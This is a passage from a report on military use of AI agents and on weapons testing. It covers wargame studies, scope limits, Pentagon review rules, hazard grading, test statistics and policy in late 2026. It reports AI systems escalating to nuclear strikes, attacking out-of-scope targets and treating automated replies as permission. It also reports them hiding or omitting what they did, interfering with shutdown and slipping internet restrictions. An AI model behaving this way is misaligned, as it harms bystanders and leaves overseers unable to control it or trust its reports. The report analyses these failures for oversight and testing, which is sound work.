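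As in an army, each level may give instructions only within the limits set by the levels above it. An email has no authority by default, just as a soldier should ignore an order from a stranger on the radio.

The differences matter more for military use. A company is at the top of the ranking, which is what the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over. An instruction's rank also depends on where it appears, not on who wrote it. A contractor's standing instruction outranks one that a general types into the user's box, and if the captain and the brigade commander both type there, their instructions rank equally. The tool's builders could add a rule to rank users, but the model would need a reliable way to identify who was typing.

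Training also makes a model likely, but not certain, to rank the right instruction first. Software that checks a digital signature, by contrast, applies a fixed rule to accept or reject it.

Nobody can hold the model to account either. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, by a writer who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, argues that the military should organise agents as subordinates under a commander's intent. But he accepts that giving an agent a post does not make it answerable, as it would a person, so the commander must own every authority and risk. He would build trust by watching how the agents perform when cut off from command. That seems sensible, though mistakes matter less in a home hobby than in military operations.

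A ranking of sources also does not settle a conflict within a single message. If the captain writes "destroy the gun" and "stay out of the town", both instructions have the same rank, so the model has to infer that the second limits the first.

### Wargames with language models

Wargames mostly show what models choose when nobody has given them a detailed list of limits.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run simulated nations. The models had no rules of engagement to follow and could choose actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons.

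*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario's wording strongly affected the models. The players had strategic guidance, which is closer to commander's intent than to ROE, so the experiment measured how far models differ from experts, not whether they obey limits. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

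*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the 2025 study covered earlier, assessed models against the law of war rather than mission rules of engagement, and all of them violated that law.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw them described in words, without numbers to show which was more extreme.

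At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which was then escalated by a rule that sometimes made actions more extreme at random to represent accidents.

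Payne describes no rules of engagement or hard limits that the models had to follow, though each had a leader's profile and a nuclear doctrine. Their choices still showed some restraint. Claude never chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 planned one nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", but the game's accident rule then turned it into all-out war.

The game's scoring probably explains part of the aggression. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. Conceding meant losing ground, so the refusal to concede may partly reflect the incentives, as with Hamilton's imaginary drone. The players might have been less aggressive if civilian deaths had counted against the winner. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

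The effect of deadlines seems more relevant to real missions, which usually have them. A planning agent that behaved well in unhurried tests might propose riskier strikes as the convoy approached the river. Payne recommends testing models under different time limits, which would take little effort.

None of these games tested whether a model follows rules of engagement given by a commander. *WARBENCH* came closer by scoring whether answers complied with the law of war.

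### Agents that exceed their scope

The best evidence on whether agents obey explicit limits comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. The instructions listed the systems in scope. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model tried to tamper with software that outsiders rely on. GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage of such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never reached that stage, but it was tested in fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the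 model could reach it, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block this behaviour, so the figures describe the model and not the product that most customers use. A military cyber unit, however, might well want those filters off.

The wording of the limit mattered a great deal. In the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to act against outside targets, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. The testers then added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49. The difference between the two instructions resembles that between the US and Sanremo defaults for ROE, and the stricter Sanremo default looks much safer for agents. But an 8 percent failure rate under a clear instruction, even in scenarios chosen to be hard, is too high for the instruction to be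 the only safeguard.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. No human was there to answer, and the test software sent a standard reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs the model treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. It also sometimes attacked a target it had classified as out of scope.

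Designers want an unsure agent to ask for permission, but asking protects nobody if the agent treats any reply as a yes. A military agent should need an approval that names the target, and separate software should check that approval, as with the drone's signed orders.

Souly and colleagues think their main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation. This may have caused some of the behaviour, they think, since a model has less reason to hold back in a scenario it has identified as harmless. They also built the test around earlier incidents, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work.

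In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes one comparison in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both organisations can be right, because they tested different situations, but a buyer who saw only one set of results would rank the two models wrongly for the situations the other set covers. OpenAI added in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

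#### Cases outside simulations

Agents have also exceeded their scope on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions.

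The software developer Simon Willison found this unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the filters. His criticism of the test is fair, but the same conditions can arise by mistake. Help Net Security reports that Claude models got into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's evaluations after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

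Smaller breaches are common too. AISI ran several models 475 times each on cyber tasks and counted actions that were out of scope or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1 percent for Claude 4.7 Opus, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1 for GPT-5.4. Most of the models did not admit to these actions when asked afterwards.

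#### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model continued without checking back for instructions or did not accurately disclose what it had done. These reports do not include how often this happened, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with its predecessor.

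One improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra was that it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure it avoided unsafe or unauthorised actions. A commander would face the same choice, because an agent that nobody can reach depends largely on persistence to be useful.

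Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later and resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. A planning agent with that habit could report that a strike was ready without mentioning that it had failed to locate the patrol.

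In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research found that several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown command during contrived software tasks.

### Whether military systems would behave this way

No public evidence shows a fielded weapon exceeding its authority in the way these agents did. The experiments used text or software tasks, and their designers often built them to provoke failure.

How well the results apply to military systems depends on what an agent can do. A drone whose software can only steer, wait and fire has few ways around a limit, especially if a geofence or runtime shield blocks the forbidden actions, while a staff agent that can search many databases and message other agents has more. The evidence is most relevant to cyber agents, because their military work would closely resemble AISI's simulated tasks.

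The Army's experience so far is good but limited. Eubank said that none of his command's agents "have strayed to this point" and credited a tight framework, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. This is some evidence that close supervision works, but little evidence about agents working alone, which matters because he also wants to reduce the guardrails step by step.

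Better evidence would come from testing the agent a unit plans to use, with the same model, filters, permissions and ROE. Some missions should be impossible to complete within the limits, and in some the commander should be out of reach. Testers would count how often the agent exceeded its authority and how often it reported doing so. If it crossed a clear limit on routine missions not designed to provoke a violation, that would be strong evidence that the problem carries over from the experiments above to military use. If it stayed within its limits through a large number of hard missions, including ones it could not recognise as tests, its users would have much less reason to worry about those experiments.

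Even a low rate of breaches could be serious at the scale the Pentagon has in mind. If a network of agents handles 10,000 tasks a day and exceeds its authority in one of every 1,000, it commits ten breaches a day. If staff catch nine of them, one still gets through. Most breaches would probably be harmless, such as opening a file that the agent had no permission to read, but one might add a target to a list that it should not be on.

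An agent's speed makes it harder for people to step in. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent that gave commanders one option every ten seconds would produce 900 in that time. Checks on an agent's authority therefore need to run before each action, because a person may respond to an alert too late.

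## Review and testing before a system is fielded

Mistakes like the drone's at the river are easiest to correct before any unit receives the drone. In the United States, senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, defined as any operational use, even of a prototype. Their decisions rest largely on tests, and a clean test record can be weaker evidence about rare accidents than it seems.

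### The senior review

Three officials must approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The department's research and engineering chief joins them before development, and its acquisition chief before fielding. The Department of Defense directive lists what they must verify:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
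|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the crews' training allow it |
| Time, area and other limits | The weapon will keep to them, or else terminate or ask | No separate check |
| Non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
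| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

Oddly, risks to non-targets, such as the patrol and the farmer, appear only in the earlier list. Officials may still consider them before fielding, because the tests must reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. But nobody has to confirm separately that the finished weapon protects bystanders as well as its designers promised.

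A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. The difference must be "substantial", but the directive gives no way to measure this. A team that retrained a classifier every month would have to judge each time whether the difference was substantial.

The senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, the operator-supervised defences described earlier, or weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Programmes must document why they qualify for an exemption and still complete testing and a legal review. Exempting supervised defences makes sense for weapons that must react within seconds and have existed for decades. However, a new air defence system like Patriot would probably be exempt, and Patriot was the weapon in two of the best-documented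 friendly-fire cases involving automation.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver clause sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require a later review. It covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply.

### Grading a friendly-fire hazard

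The directive also requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the department's standard for system safety. Engineers grade each hazard on a matrix of severity and probability, much as staffs grade the risks of an operation. The probability ranges below are the standard's example figures.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
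| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

One hazard is that a single-use drone attacks the gun while a patrol with an out-of-date position report is nearby. Any death is classed as "catastrophic", whether the drone kills one soldier or ten. In the earlier example, the chance of killing friendly troops was 2 percent when striking at once and 0.5 percent when checking first. The first chance is "probable" and the second "occasional", and the risk is graded high in both cases. Checking first therefore cuts the chance to a quarter without changing the grade, while a smaller cut, from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,100, would lower the grade to serious.

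As in operations, the grade of a risk decides who may accept it. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but the decision on a high one goes to the acquisition executive of the whole service. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Soldiers like those in the patrol therefore have an indirect say, but people like the farmer have no representative.

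The result also depends on the unit for which the engineers calculate the probability. If each of 500 single-use drones has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing friendly troops, the hazard is "remote" for each drone. One reusable drone that made all 500 attacks, with the same risk in each, would have about a 22 percent chance of killing friendly troops during its life, which is "frequent", even though the expected harm is the same.

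The standard has a separate method for software because the chance that software will fail is hard to estimate. Engineers grade the software by how much control it has and how severe an accident could be, and the grade determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. Software that controls a potentially lethal function when nobody can intervene gets the strictest treatment, including analysis of its design and code. That analysis helps less with a neural network than with ordinary software, because most of the network's behaviour comes from learned weights that nobody can read like code.

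Engineers must also prefer to design a hazard out rather than add a safety device, and prefer a device to a warning or procedure. Telling patrols to report every 15 minutes is a procedure, so it is among the least preferred options. A drone that could not attack without a recent report from every nearby patrol would be safer by this standard, but it might never fire at the river.

### What a clean test record proves

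Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Any weapon with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

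| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100, the limit for one attack in the earlier example | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000, where "remote" begins | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000, for a 1 percent risk over 100 attacks | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in a million, where "improbable" begins | 3 million |

A test range that staged ten realistic attacks a day would need 300 days without a failure to support a claim that a drone's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the drone failed once, the testers would need about 4,700 trials in total for the same claim. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed limit, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

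The trials also have to be independent. If testers ran each of 30 scenes 100 times, and the drone nearly always did the same thing in the same scene, they would learn about as much from the 3,000 results as from 30 trials, which can show at best that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

Testers can run far fewer trials if they stage the dangerous situation. Suppose a friendly patrol is near the target in 2 percent of attacks. Most ordinary trials then don't test whether the drone would spare a patrol. If the drone holds fire in 60 trials with a patrol present, testers can conclude that it would attack in less than about 5 percent of such cases. Five percent of 2 percent is 1 in 1,000, so these 60 trials support the same claim as 3,000 ordinary ones. But the claim now depends on the 2 percent figure, which comes from a staff estimate and not from the test.

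### New software, new terrain and an adapting enemy

That estimate can change as soon as the unit moves. In a town where patrols are near a third of the targets, the same 60 trials would support only an estimate of less than about 1.7 percent. The drone might also behave differently around a patrol in streets than in open country, and then even the 5 percent bound would no longer hold.

A software update raises a similar problem. Strictly, testers should restart their count of trials unless they can show that the change does not affect the relevant behaviour. The directive requires further testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, and a big enough change may require a new test of the whole system. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon's autonomy quickly, which helps them correct faults. But a team that released an update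 every two weeks would need to run more than 200 trials a day to keep its claim of 1 in 1,000 current.

New software rules may catch some bad changes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that treats AI-generated code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models and important datasets they used, which would help investigators after an accident.

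The enemy is harder to account for, because the 3/n rule assumes that the conditions in which a weapon fails occur at random. An enemy looks for those conditions and creates them as often as possible, so a fault that appeared once in 10,000 trials could appear every day in a war. The directive therefore requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries". Testers trying to fool the weapon can find faults that random trials would miss, but if they find none, that result does not provide an estimate of the failure rate.

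Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, and it is good for finding faults and checking that an update has not reintroduced an old one. It is much weaker evidence that no faults remain. If the simulator's programmers assumed that position reports arrive within a minute, a million simulated attacks would never include a patrol that last reported 70 minutes ago. Testers should use live trials partly to check the simulator's predictions.

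Monitoring a system after it is fielded shows how it behaves in actual combat, including in situations nobody thought to simulate. The drawback is that some faults are discovered only when they kill soldiers or civilians. Recording near misses reduces this problem, because a drone that locks onto a patrol and then turns away has revealed a fault without killing anyone.

### The accountability office's review of ten projects

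In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" guidance. According to the review, the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one use each. Not all ten uses are weapons; they include automatic target recognition and AI agents.

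Most of the teams on ten Pentagon AI projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six Responsible AI tenets. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

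The six projects that identified risks are probably not the ones to worry about, because a team has to look for risks to find them. The three answers on monitoring are more troubling, because a weapon's safety case depends heavily on noticing when conditions change. But some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small share of 378. The auditors also asked about procedures, so their survey does not show how often any of these systems fails.

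The office that supports this work is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Senior reviewers must verify that a weapon's AI is consistent with that plan, which seems hard to do thoroughly while nearly half of it is incomplete. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to give the office's working council a charter, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

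The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also shifted. GAO notes that the department's January 2026 strategy ties the term to using models free from supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. This change addresses the dispute with Anthropic but does not make classifiers more reliable.

### US policy in late 2026

On 5 June, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering an update of the directive, so the 90-day deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon seems not to have published a revision by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine. The 2023 text remains the only public version of the review.

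The White House memorandum, which orders a yearly review of the directive, gives some idea of what an update must cover. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", where a clean test record is least informative. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Read strictly, this seems to rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can override after launch, though the drafters probably did not mean to ban it.

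The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. It ordered plans for an AI test range and a classified annex as well, so some of the details may be secret. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the update could substantially change policy on autonomous warfare. Just Security argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

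The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 affects how people use AI after the review. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-supported decisions but contains none. There is also no public sign of a test that targeting software must pass before a headquarters relies on it, since the directive's review covers only weapons.

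#### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises its main rules:

- Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk.
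- Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of getting the information they need.
- If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will give interim, conditional or time-limited approval.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

A spokesperson for the task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo does not change the rules on when crews may use these weapons.

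It is sensible to count delay as a risk, because soldiers can die while officials wait for paperwork. How the ban on repeated reviews applies depends on what counts as a material change. An unaltered jammer that one service cleared for a desert outpost could disable friendly drones or disrupt other equipment at a busy airfield. Reviewers should treat the move to an airfield as a new use.

#### A new command and a draft law

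Hegseth announced on 30 September that the military would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo under which the command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act in time.

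The command would have powers like those of a military service. The directive assigns the design and testing of autonomous weapons to the existing services, the special operations command and the defence agencies. If the new command bought its own weapons, an updated directive would have to make the command responsible for testing them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June, would put the senior review into law and specify how the department must verify and test these weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require weapons to keep records of their target selection and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could supply much of the data missing from the combat record, if units reported honestly. The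 draft also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for military AI in JSP 936, published in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout defence, including weapons and also software that proposes targets, which the US directive does not cover. They rely mainly on risk assessments and on named senior officers who answer for AI in each part of the ministry. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain to review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

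No treaty sets a testing standard for autonomous weapons. UN talks dropped a draft requirement for "predictable" and "reliable" operation, and were due to report to the November 2026 review conference of the UN weapons convention. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. A binding requirement for thousands of trials was therefore never realistic there.

### Speed against more testing

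In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument is strongest for defences against drones, because the people they would protect are already under attack. Extra testing is also less useful when the enemy changes tactics every few weeks, because some results are out of date before the testers finish.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI. In this view, crews need to know where a system stops working, which they can learn only through testing and training. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes an earlier GAO report that made 13 recommendations for improving testing to get weapons to troops sooner. A fault may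 take a week to fix if testers find it early, but it can ground the fleet once the weapon is fielded.

This example uses invented figures to compare the two arguments. Suppose a new counter-drone weapon would save a total of two soldiers a month across 100 bases, so three more months of testing would lead to six deaths. Without the extra testing, each base has a 1 percent chance per year of shooting down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard, which comes to ten expected deaths across all the bases over five years. The extra testing would prevent more deaths than the delay causes only if it removed more than 60 percent of that risk.

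A partial release could do better than either choice. If the ten most threatened bases suffer 80 percent of the losses to drones, giving them the weapon at once would save about five of the six lives. Three months of friendly-fire risk at ten bases adds only about 0.05 expected deaths, or somewhat more if those bases have more air traffic than average. This is a good argument for the interim approvals in Hegseth's memo, provided each one has an end date and testing continues in the meantime.

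The same reasoning is a weaker argument for rushing an offensive swarm into service. A commander can usually attack with other weapons while testers finish their work, so delay is less deadly, and a mistake could kill many more people than there are in one aircraft's crew.

More money would also make the choice easier, since three test ranges could finish 3,000 trials in 100 days instead of 300. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.
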